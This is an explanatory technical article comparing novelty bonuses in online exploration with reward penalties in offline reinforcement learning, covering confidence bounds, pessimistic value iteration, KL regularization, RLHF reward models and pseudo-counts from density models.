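# Novelty bonuses and reward penalties: what exploration research predicts about pessimism in reinforcement learning

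## Novelty bonuses, reward penalties and the uncertainty behind both

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Researchers often adjust those rewards with a second number, which measures how unfamiliar a situation is given the data so far. If the agent can gather new data, they add the number, so the agent seeks out what it has not yet seen. If the agent must learn from a fixed set of records, they subtract the number, so the agent keeps to what the records cover. The formula can be the same in both cases, with only the sign changed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) built a learning method on this reversal by subtracting the kind of bonus that exploration research had developed.

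The added amount is a novelty bonus and the subtracted amount is a reward penalty. In the simplest version both are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the situation appears in the data, so after a hundred encounters each is a tenth of its size after one. The bonus goes with optimism, which means acting on the upper end of the range of values that the data allow, and the penalty goes with pessimism, which means acting on the lower end. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes optimism as encouraging an agent to leave the region its data cover and pessimism as encouraging it to stay inside.

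### The basic vocabulary

A toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) is enough to explain the terms. An agent starts on one of the three inner squares in a column of five and can move up or down. The episode ends when it reaches either end.

A state is the agent's situation, here the square it occupies. An action is a move it can make there, such as stepping down. The reward is the number that follows an action, here 1 for entering the bottom square and 0 for any other move. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "always step down". The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy, usually with later rewards counted for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, then under the policy "always step down" the inner square next to the goal has a value of 1, the square above it 0.9,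 and the square above that 0.81. Practical problems have the same parts on a larger scale. In an example from Steier (2025), *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is the choice of a treatment.

Bootstrapping means estimating a state's value from the estimated value of the next state, without waiting for the episode to end. In Murphy's worked example, all estimates start at zero. In the first episode the agent reaches the goal by chance, and the estimate for stepping down from the lowest inner square rises to 1. In the second episode it steps from the middle square to the lowest one and sets the middle estimate to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the top inner square gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimates, along with any errors in them, spread backward one square at a time, even though the agent has received a reward in only one place.

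In symbols, let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, let $r$ be the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount (0.9 above). A standard method called Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum in that target causes much of the trouble that follows. Murphy illustrates this with a fork in the road. Turning right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Turning left leads to a choice of many actions, whose rewards vary randomly around an average of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so left is slightly worse. But suppose there are ten actions on the left and the agent has tried each of them once. The highest of ten such rewards averages about 1.4, so an agent that takes the maximum of its estimates will rate the left turn highly. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the largest introduces a bias. The less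 data the agent has about the options, the more its estimates vary and the more the largest one overestimates the true value.

### Learning with and without new data

An online reinforcement learning agent collects new data while it learns, whereas an offline agent has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or the logs of a recommendation system. Jiang and Xie explain that offline learning makes sense when patients or users are part of the environment, because no accurate simulator exists and an agent that experiments on real people will make some of its worst decisions early, when it has the least information.

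As Rezaeifar and colleagues point out, an online agent that wrongly gives an action a high value will go on to choose that action, receive the real reward and revise the estimate. Some overestimation even helps, because it leads the agent to explore. An offline agent gets no such correction. A neural network that estimates values outputs a number for any action, including actions that no record contains, and the maximum selects the highest number whether or not any record supports it. Bootstrapping then carries that number back into the estimates for earlier states.

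Suppose that in some state the dataset supports a value of 0.9 for one action, while the network outputs 1.5 for an action that was never recorded there. The maximum is 1.5, so after discounting, the preceding state gets a target of 1.35. That target would be impossible in Murphy's column of squares, where no state can be worth more than 1, but nothing in the dataset would contradict it.

Subtracting a penalty helps only if the penalty sits in the right place. The obvious step is to replace the reward $r$ by $r - b(s,a)$, where $b$ is the novelty bonus from exploration research. Rezaeifar and colleagues show why this fails. Offline training updates the value only of state-action pairs that come from the dataset, and for those pairs the bonus is close to zero, because they are familiar by construction. The unfamiliar action enters through the maximum over next actions, so they put the charge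 there:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big( Q(s',a') - b(s',a') \big).$$

A penalty of 0.7 on the unrecorded action lowers its value from 1.5 to 0.8, so the maximum falls on the recorded action instead. The two placements lead to the same sequence of policies if the algorithm computes values exactly for every state and action. Practical algorithms cannot do that, so the choice of placement matters.

An offline agent also cannot correct a penalty that is too large. If the penalty makes the agent avoid a good action, the agent collects no new data that could lower the penalty. An online agent with a badly measured bonus wastes time exploring, but the data it collects can correct the bonus.

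### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences. The state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes it, developers first train a language model to imitate example answers, then sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores any response. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to the other, so a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores, usually with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution of responses moves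 away from that of a reference policy, here the model that reinforcement learning started from. If training goes on long enough, the responses stop resembling those in the comparisons, and the score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stagnates or falls. Researchers call this failure overoptimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives preventing it as a purpose of the KL penalty.

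RLHF is no longer the only method developers use to train a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it alongside a newer method that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Reward models remain important for qualities that no program can verify, such as style, and Lambert regards the learned reward in those cases as at best a proxy for the true objective.

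In RLHF, the human comparisons used to train the reward model serve as an offline dataset. The language model can write new responses during training, and the reward model scores each one, but nobody compares them. A score that is too high therefore stays too high, and training steers the language model toward responses that receive such scores, much as the maximum in Q-learning selects an overestimated action. RLHF lacks only human judgments of the new responses, whereas an offline agent lacks data on both the reward for an untried action and what happens after it.

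This difference changes where a penalty should be applied. Ackermann and colleagues, following common practice, treat a prompt and its response as a complete episode, so there is no next state to bootstrap from. The language model writes the responses that the reward model scores, so a penalty subtracted directly from the score does fall on unfamiliar inputs. Subtracting the penalty from the reward fails in offline Q-learning but should therefore work in RLHF. This is an inference from the two set-ups, not an experimental finding.

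Ackermann and colleagues also provide evidence that the mismatch between data and policy is a cause of overoptimization. They show theoretically that even unlimited comparisons sampled from the starting model may not lead to the best policy, because the reward model best fits responses that the trained model no longer writes. This argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgment everywhere, which seems safe. They also retrained the reward model in stages on the same labels, giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy would be likely to produce. The resulting language models did better than those from standard RLHF on a summarization task and a chatbot task. Reweighting old labels should have gained little if the shift away from the data were harmless.

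KL penalties and reward penalties overlap, but a KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from its reference policy, while a reward penalty depends on how much an input differs from the data behind the reward estimate. A response can be rare under the starting model and still resemble much of the reward model's training data, for instance if developers gathered comparisons from several models. However, Rezaeifar and colleagues proved that subtracting a bonus is a limiting case of a KL penalty whose reference policy is built from the bonus and gives high probability to actions with a low bonus.

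*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, where only a pre-collected preference dataset is available, from online RLHF, where developers can collect more comparisons during training. With new comparisons, the adjustment to the reward is again a bonus instead of a penalty. The algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a preference between them, and refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. It then adds a bonus to the learned reward before updating the policy.

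### Two kinds of uncertainty

Novelty bonuses and reward penalties both treat unfamiliarity as a stand-in for uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data can't reduce. If you toss a fair coin ten times, the share of heads will typically miss the true 50% by about 16 percentage points. With 10,000 tosses, the typical miss falls to half a point because there is less epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric uncertainty remains, so the next toss is as hard to predict as the first. If a coin in a closed box has heads on both sides and you don't know it, your uncertainty about what it will show is entirely epistemic, and one look at both sides removes it.

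Human preferences contain both kinds of uncertainty. If thousands of raters split evenly over two summaries, the next rater is about equally likely to prefer either one, even though the reward model was trained on ample data for that pair. But if no rater has ever seen a response in a particular style, a few comparisons might settle whether people like it.

Exploration can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so a novelty bonus should track that, and so should a penalty for missing data. A count does this well, since $1/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 0.01 after 10,000 tosses of the fair coin. In large problems, researchers need substitutes for the count. Murphy describes training several value networks on the same data and using the variance of their outputs as a penalty. Other measures use prediction error, on the reasoning that a network predicts familiar things well, but they can mix up the two kinds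 of uncertainty. If the bonus is the surprise of an outcome, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigned to it, then a perfect model of a fair coin still yields a bonus of about 0.69 on every toss.

Exploration researchers call this fault the noisy TV problem. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error can end up watching a television that shows random images. Its prediction error there never falls, so it keeps collecting the bonus without learning anything.

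Bonuses can also fail by fading too early. A count-based bonus shrinks with every visit, as it should, but this changes the reward while the agent is still learning from it. The bonus for entering a new region may be nearly gone before the agent has learned to return there reliably or has found what lies beyond it.

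## Visit counts: adding the bonus online, subtracting it offline

The $1/\sqrt n$ in the simplest bonus and penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result in statistics that limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. Suppose an action pays rewards between 0 and 1 with true mean $\mu$, and $n$ independent tries gave an average of $\hat\mu$. Then

$$P\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

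To turn this into a bonus, pick an error probability $\delta$ that you can live with, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $t$:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad c=\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean lies within $c/\sqrt n$ of the observed average, where the constant $c$ sets the level of confidence. At $c=1$ the interval may miss the true mean up to 27% of the time, and at $c=1.36$ up to 5%. For the intervals of ten actions to all hold at once with 95% confidence, $c$ must be about 1.73, because each interval gets only a tenth of the allowed error. The upper confidence bound is $\hat\mu+c/\sqrt n$, and the lower confidence bound is $\hat\mu-c/\sqrt n$.

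Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analyzed an exploration method that uses the upper end. In the version known as MBIE-EB (the last two letters stand for "exploration bonus"), the agent estimates from its counts how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and then solves for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

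Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities, and $\beta$ plays the role of $c$. Because the bonus is part of the recursion, it spreads backward to earlier states like any other reward. With a discount of 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 that lies two steps away adds about 0.4 to the value of the current state, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach it.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses the lower end of the confidence interval for offline learning. In the simplest case, a single choice among several actions, its algorithm takes the action with the highest $\hat\mu-b$, where $b$ is the Hoeffding width above with the error probability split among the actions. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

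Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, had already proposed pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) for decisions that unfold over several steps. They describe its penalty as the exploration bonus with its sign flipped. PEVI works backward from the last step of the episode. At each step, it uses the records to estimate each action's reward plus the value of the state that follows, subtracts the penalty, and limits the result to between zero and the largest total reward still attainable. It then takes the highest result among the actions as the value of the state.

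### Two options with the same formula

Take two options and set $c=1$.

| Option | Observations | Mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The explorer compares upper bounds and tries B, while the offline learner compares lower bounds and takes A. No option can be worth more than 1, so an explorer that truncates its bounds would lower B's to 1.00, but it would still try B.

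Suppose B is truly worth 0.50. As the explorer keeps trying it, B's average drifts down and its interval narrows. If the average were exactly 0.50, B's upper bound would fall to 0.70, level with A's, after 25 observations. The four lucky early results stay in the average and delay this to about 33 observations, after which the explorer goes back to A. The explorer will return to B now and then, since A's upper bound also falls with use, but it will take B only a little over 100 times in all, because by then B's upper bound is down to 0.60 and A's never falls below that.

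The offline learner was right to take A in that case. But if B is truly worth 0.90, every choice of A gives up 0.30 in reward, and the loss will never show up in the records. Seven observations of B averaging 0.90 would raise its lower bound to 0.52, above A's, but an agent can't get those observations without choosing B.

The offline choice also depends heavily on $c$. Below $c=0.25$, option B has the higher lower bound and the learner takes it, as it would with no penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that their rule becomes "pick the highest average" as the penalty shrinks to zero, and "pick whatever the data contain most often", which is plain imitation, as it grows without limit. An explorer with a badly chosen $c$ sees the results and can adjust. Rezaeifar and colleagues chose the scale of their offline penalty from five values between 0.1 and 10 by comparing how well the trained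 agents performed. A hospital working only from old records could not do this.

### What each guarantee depends on

The same short argument justifies both rules. Write $b(a)=c/\sqrt{n(a)}$, let $a^*$ be the best action, and suppose that every interval contains its true mean. An online agent picks the action $a_t$ with the highest upper bound, so

$$\mu(a^*)\le\hat\mu(a^*)+b(a^*)\le\hat\mu(a_t)+b(a_t)\le\mu(a_t)+2b(a_t).$$

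Its loss on that choice is at most twice the bonus of the action it took. An offline agent picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound, so

$$\mu(\hat a)\ge\hat\mu(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\ge\hat\mu(a^*)-b(a^*)\ge\mu(a^*)-2b(a^*).$$

Its loss is at most twice the penalty on the best action, whether or not it ever takes that action.

Online, the quantity that limits the loss shrinks with use, because taking an action raises its count. If the agent takes one action $N$ times, the bonuses add up to $c$ times

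$$1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}+\dots+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\le 2\sqrt N.$$

The sum is 18.6 after 100 tries and 198.5 after 10,000, so the average bonus per try falls from 0.19 to 0.02. With $K$ actions, the bonuses add up to at most $2c\sqrt{KN}$. The total loss over all choices, called regret, therefore grows much more slowly than the number of choices.

Offline, the count of the best action is fixed once data collection ends. In the example, the bound on the loss is 0.20 if A is the best option and 1.00 if B is. The second bound is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed 1.

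Jin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for several steps, that PEVI's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. In Murphy's column of squares, the best policy from the top inner square steps down three times. Suppose the records contain those three moves 400, 400 and 16 times, and take $c=1$ for illustration. (Real multi-step penalties need a larger constant, because total rewards range more widely than single ones.) The penalties are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25, so the loss is at most 0.70, and 0.50 of that comes from the move with only 16 records. Extra records of upward moves would not improve the bound, because the best policy never makes those moves.

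Jin and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why offline learning goes wrong. One is that the data may contain little information about the best policy, and they prove that no algorithm can remove this loss. The other, which they call spurious correlation, is the bias from picking the largest of several noisy estimates, as in Murphy's fork-in-the-road example. A valid penalty removes this second loss because a lower bound does not overstate the value of the action the agent picks.

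Rashidinejad and colleagues give a case where all the harm comes from the second loss. The best action always pays 0.5 and fills most of the dataset. Each of the other actions pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and appears only a few times in the data. Some action with a single record is then fairly likely to have paid 1, which gives it the highest average. More data does not fix this if the extra records keep the same proportions and some action always stays rare. They prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 records, a problem of this general kind exists in which the best action makes up about 90% of the data and picking the highest average still loses nearly 0.3 in expectation. With ten actions, 1,000 records and an error probability of one in a thousand, their penalty would lower the score of an action with one record paying 1 to about −1.2, and that of an action with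 900 records averaging 0.5 to 0.43.

How much data an offline learner needs depends on a ratio called $C^*$. For each action in each state, the ratio compares how often the best policy takes that action with how often it appears in the data, and $C^*$ is the largest of these values. If the data come from the best policy itself, $C^*$ is 1. For a single choice, the penalized rule loses on the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ with $N$ records, up to a logarithm. In the two-option example, B makes up 4 of the 104 records, so if B is best, $C^*$ is 26 and $\sqrt{26/104}=0.5$. This equals B's penalty because $N/C^*$ is the number of records of the best action.

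Jiang and Xie explain that offline methods without pessimism need data that cover every policy under consideration, whereas pessimistic methods need data that cover only one good policy. That policy need not be the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the penalized rule does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. An online agent needs no prior coverage because it creates its own by exploring. Steier notes that if the data miss something the target policy does, making $C^*$ infinite, reliable offline improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

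Perhaps surprisingly, the offline learner can need less data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the smallest sample sizes that any algorithm could manage in the two settings. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon$, these are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(online)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^4SC^*}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(offline)}.$$

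With 100 actions and $C^*=2$, the offline figure is 50 times smaller, because records from a competent practitioner spare the learner from trying the other 99 actions in each state. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimistic value iteration reaches the offline minimum at every level of accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, if the penalty also accounts for how much the outcomes vary.

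### Where the penalty must enter

PEVI subtracts its penalty from every action in every state, including actions with no records. A method that trains a neural network on recorded transitions cannot do this directly, which is why Rezaeifar and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the bootstrapped value of the next state.

On paper the two are equivalent. Let $Q_k$ be the estimates after $k$ rounds under the reward placement:

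$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')\Big].$$

Let $Q'_k$ be the estimates under the next-value placement:

$$Q'_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'}\big(Q'_k(s',a')-b(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

If $Q'_k=Q_k+b$ in some round, the bracket in the second equation equals $Q_k(s',a')$. The second equation's right-hand side then exceeds the first's by $b(s,a)$, so $Q'_{k+1}=Q_{k+1}+b$. The relation therefore holds in every round if it holds at the start. The reward placement picks the action with the highest $Q_k$, and the next-value placement picks the action with the highest $Q'_k-b$, which equals $Q_k$. Both end at the policy that earns the most reward after penalties over the whole episode.

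The proof assumes that each round updates every state-action pair, which offline training does not do. Under the reward placement, the unrecorded action in the earlier example would therefore keep its value of 1.5. The next-value placement does not depend on such updates, since the algorithm computes the penalty at the moment when it takes the maximum. The policy needs the same subtraction when it chooses its own actions. For this reason Rezaeifar and colleagues put the penalty into both parts of their agent, the network that estimates values and the network that picks actions. (Random network distillation, an obvious choice of bonus, performed poorly in their experiments, so they measured novelty in another way.)

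Shi and colleagues, however, do subtract a penalty of the form $c/\sqrt n$ in updates of recorded pairs only, and prove that their method works. Their algorithm keeps a table with a separate entry for each pair, starting at zero. Rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value, and an action with no records stays there. Because the table does not generalize, it never produces a 1.5 for an untried action. The penalty instead keeps values low for actions that appear in the data only once or twice, where a count-based penalty is large. Rezaeifar and colleagues had in mind a bonus learned by a network, which training drives to nearly zero on everything in the dataset.

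Placement therefore matters most when a network generalizes from recorded actions to unrecorded ones, as it does in offline reinforcement learning at any realistic scale.

### The penalty as a limit of KL regularization

Many offline methods use no novelty measure and instead charge the policy for moving away from the policy that produced the data. Rezaeifar and colleagues connect the two approaches by building a reference policy out of the bonus:

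$$\pi_b(a\mid s)\propto\exp\!\big(-\beta\,b(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

The number $\beta$ scales the bonus. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the reference policy prefers familiar actions, with lower temperatures giving sharper preferences. Now let the agent choose a policy $\pi$ in each state that maximizes its expected value minus a KL penalty of weight $\tau$:

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(s,a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}.$$

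Substituting the definition of $\pi_b$ turns this into

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\big[Q(s,a)-\Delta(s,a)\big]+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi),\qquad \Delta(s,a)=\beta b(s,a)+\tau\ln\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta b(s,a')/\tau},$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy, which is larger when a policy spreads its choices more evenly. The KL penalty thus amounts to a deduction from each action's value plus a preference for spreading out. As $\tau$ goes to zero the preference disappears, and the deduction becomes $\beta$ times the gap between the action's bonus and the smallest bonus in that state. If every recorded state has some action with a bonus of zero, the deduction is just $\beta b(s,a)$, and the result is the next-value placement.

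With the earlier numbers (values of 0.9 and 1.5, bonuses of 0 and 0.7, $\beta=1$), the agent picks the recorded action 55% of the time at $\tau=0.5$, 73% at $\tau=0.1$ and practically always at $\tau=0.01$. The penalty does not vanish as its weight $\tau$ goes to zero, because the reference policy gives the unfamiliar action a probability that shrinks roughly as $e^{-0.7/\tau}$. The logarithm of that probability grows in magnitude as fast as $\tau$ falls.

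The smallest bonus in the formula matters for counts because a count-based bonus never quite reaches zero. If every action in a state has a bonus of 0.5, the KL version deducts nothing, because no action is less familiar than the others. Subtracting $b$ from the reward deducts 0.5 and lowers the value of every path to that state. A KL penalty should therefore do less than a reward penalty to keep an agent away from states where every action is unfamiliar. This is a prediction from the formula, not an experimental result.

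### When the novelty signal is wrong

A novelty signal can be wrong in two ways. A well-known input can look new (false novelty), for example when a database lists one treatment under several names and splits its count. An unknown input can look well known (false familiarity), for example when two treatments share one code.

In the two-option example, either error can mislead the offline learner. If A's count is wrongly recorded as 4, its lower bound drops from 0.50 to 0.10, below B's 0.20, and the learner chooses B over its best-tested option. If instead B's count is wrongly recorded as 100 while its average still rests on four results, B's lower bound rises to 0.60 and the learner also chooses B. Whether an error misleads the explorer depends on the averages. If B's four results had averaged 0.55, its correct upper bound of 1.05 would have led the explorer to test it. With a false count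 of 100, B's upper bound would be only 0.65, and the explorer would stay with A.

| Error | Bonus, agent gathers data | Penalty, data are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| False novelty | The agent spends tries on something it already knows. New data correct this as long as each visit lowers the bonus. | The agent avoids an action that the data support. New data would not correct this even after deployment, because the agent does not take the action. |
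| False familiarity | The agent passes over something it should test. New data do not correct this unless the agent gets there by chance. | The agent trusts an estimate with little behind it. The fixed data cannot correct this. After deployment, the outcomes can, if someone records them and retrains the agent. |

The entries are inferred from how the two rules choose actions. If an error draws the agent toward an input, new data correct the error because the agent sees what happens there. A bonus attracts the agent to an input that wrongly appears novel, while a penalty repels it. These effects are roughly reversed when an input wrongly appears familiar.

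Jin and colleagues' proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, so a single case of false familiarity, where the penalty is too small, can void the guarantee. A penalty that is too large leaves the guarantee valid and weakens it only if the best policy would incur that penalty along its path. These bounds therefore favor erring toward false novelty, where the penalty is too large. But they assume that the data cover a good policy, and a uniformly inflated penalty pushes the agent toward imitating the policy that collected the data.

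### Is pessimism necessary?

Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into the shared formula. They argue that the reasons for optimism and pessimism are very different, because offline methods use uncertainty to find and rule out poorly recorded actions, while online methods may favor those same actions. The two chains of inequalities above support this view. Although the arithmetic is the same, the online bound depends on the action the agent took and the offline bound depends on the action it should have taken.

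In problems with a single choice, the upper-bound rule achieves the best possible regret online, but Rashidinejad and colleagues found that no one setting of $c$ makes the lower-bound rule the best possible for every dataset. If the best action makes up more than half the data, copying the most common action has an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of records, far faster than $1/\sqrt N$. A penalty large enough to match that rate does badly when the best action is rarer. In their analysis, the problem disappears once there are at least two states, so it probably isn't serious in practice.

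A more basic objection is that pessimism may not be better than its alternatives even offline. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) analyzes rules for making a single choice that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each option's average reward. A rule is optimistic if the multiple is positive, pessimistic if it is negative and greedy if it is zero. With a suitable adjustment, every such rule is close to the best possible when judged by its worst case over all problems.

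For example, option A could be worth anything from 0.50 to 0.70, and option B anything from 0.20 to 1.00. Taking A loses at most 0.50, if A is worth 0.50 and B is worth 1.00. Taking B also loses at most 0.50, if B is worth 0.20 and A is worth 0.70. The largest possible loss is the same for both, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

This result is compatible with the one showing that picking the highest average can fail badly where pessimism succeeds, because the two cover different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that the data contain the best action reasonably often, which excludes the problems where pessimism does worst. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* makes no such assumption and finds that no offline rule can be the best possible on each problem separately. To justify pessimism, it has to switch to a criterion that allows larger errors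 on problems where the value of the best action is hard to estimate. The case for a penalty therefore depends on whether the people or programs that produced the data already acted fairly well. That seems a fair assumption for records from competent doctors, but not for logs of random behavior.

Rules can also be judged by their average performance over many problems. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) chooses the greedy rule because it suits that measure better than pessimism does. It also notes that the two rules agree if the uncertainty is the same everywhere. With 25 observations of each option, each option's penalty would be 0.20, so both rules would pick the option with the higher average.

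A Bayesian estimate can have some of the same effect as a penalty. Suppose experience with similar options suggests that they are typically worth 0.50, and give that experience the weight of ten observations. The estimate for B falls from 0.70 to 0.56 and the one for A only from 0.60 to 0.59, so a greedy learner now chooses A. With the weight of two observations, B stays ahead at 0.63. Like a penalty, this correction affects options with few observations most, but it pulls estimates toward a typical value instead of the worst one, so it would raise the estimate for an option with four bad results.

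Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) built a full offline method on the Bayesian view in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They start with two slot-machine arms, where all the data come from one arm that pays out half the time. They fit several models to the data and measure uncertainty by how much the models' predictions differ, which is about ten times as much for the unseen arm. An agent with a large enough penalty on this uncertainty pulls the recorded arm in all 100 test rounds, however good the other arm is. An agent trained on the whole range of plausible models, without a penalty, learns to try the unseen arm briefly and then commit to the better one. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the unseen arm is worse and much more if it is better.

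On larger tasks, removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values it prevented. Ni and colleagues address this by simulating long stretches of behavior, typically 64 to 512 steps, in the learned models before bootstrapping. With a discount of 0.99, the target includes 99% of an estimated value one step ahead but only about 8% of one 256 steps ahead. Their algorithm performed on par with the leading conservative methods across 33 datasets and set new best results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage, which fits the point about who produced the data.

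This is good evidence that offline training does not always need an explicit penalty. However, the advantage in the slot-machine example comes from feedback during the test, so the agent is not really confined to its records. In the two-option example, an agent with 100 choices ahead and a result after each would lose about 4 points by exploring B if B is worth 0.50, and would gain about 30 if B is worth 0.90. An agent that must commit once, or that never sees the outcome, cannot benefit from exploring in this way. Ni and colleagues also still measure unfamiliarity, but their algorithm uses it to stop a simulated path when the models disagree too much, rather than to penalize the reward.

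The overestimation may also come partly from how the networks train. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, states that pessimism is often necessary when the data cover only part of the problem. It also states that normalizing a network's internal features, or resetting the network, shows some potential to replace the usual ways of restraining value estimates.

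## Pseudo-counts and elliptical bonuses: estimating counts when inputs never repeat

Visit counts work only if situations repeat, and in large problems they almost never do. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often shrink each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of gray, which still leaves about $10^{1593}$ possible images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{94}$ possible twenty-piece passages of text. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that in such problems the next input almost always has a count of zero.

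An explorer that gives every new frame the same bonus has no reason to prefer an unknown room to a known room in which one enemy has moved. If a penalty uses exact counts, a response that differs by one comma from a well-tested response gets the same penalty as gibberish, so the agent can do little more than copy responses from its data. Bonuses and penalties both need an estimate that counts similar inputs in the data as partial repeats.

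### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Bellemare and colleagues start from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible input and adjusts those probabilities as it trains on more inputs. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an input $x$ now, and $\rho'$ its probability after the model trains on $x$ once more. If $x$ had appeared $N$ times among $n$ observations, its frequency would be $N/n$, and one more appearance would raise that to $(N+1)/(n+1)$. The method looks for the two numbers that make the model's probabilities fit this pattern:

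$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

The first equation gives $\hat N=\rho\,\hat n$. Putting this into the second gives $\hat n(\rho'-\rho)=1-\rho'$, so

$$\hat n=\frac{1-\rho'}{\rho'-\rho},\qquad \hat N=\frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

Here $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count and $\hat n$ the pseudo-count total. Suppose one more observation raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02. The total is then 0.98/0.01 = 98 and the pseudo-count is 0.98. These values reproduce both probabilities, since 0.98/98 = 0.01 and 1.98/99 = 0.02. The input counts as seen about once, and the bonus $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is 1.01. If the probability had risen only from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count would be 99 and the bonus 0.10. The starting probability is the same in both cases, so the bonuses differ only because one more observation raises it by different amounts.

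If the density model is a plain table of frequencies, the pseudo-count equals the real count. If training on one frame also raises the probability of similar frames, their pseudo-counts rise too.

The formula requires $\rho'\ge\rho$, and Bellemare and colleagues call a model with this property learning-positive. If training on $x$ leaves its probability unchanged, the denominator is zero, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero. If the probability falls from 0.010 to 0.009, the pseudo-count is −9.9, and $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is not a real number.

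Neural networks can violate the condition, because a training step can overshoot. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* when they replaced the original, simpler image model with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. They computed the prediction gain $PG=\ln\rho'-\ln\rho$, set negative gains to zero, and approximated the count as $\hat N\approx 1/(e^{PG}-1)$.

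Setting a negative gain to zero makes the pseudo-count infinite. An explorer then loses the bonus on one frame but can still receive it on the next visit. In a pessimistic method, the same change removes the penalty exactly where the density model failed, and the maximum in Q-learning favors actions with no penalty. The formula implies that treating a negative gain as a pseudo-count of zero would be safer offline, but this is not an experimental result.

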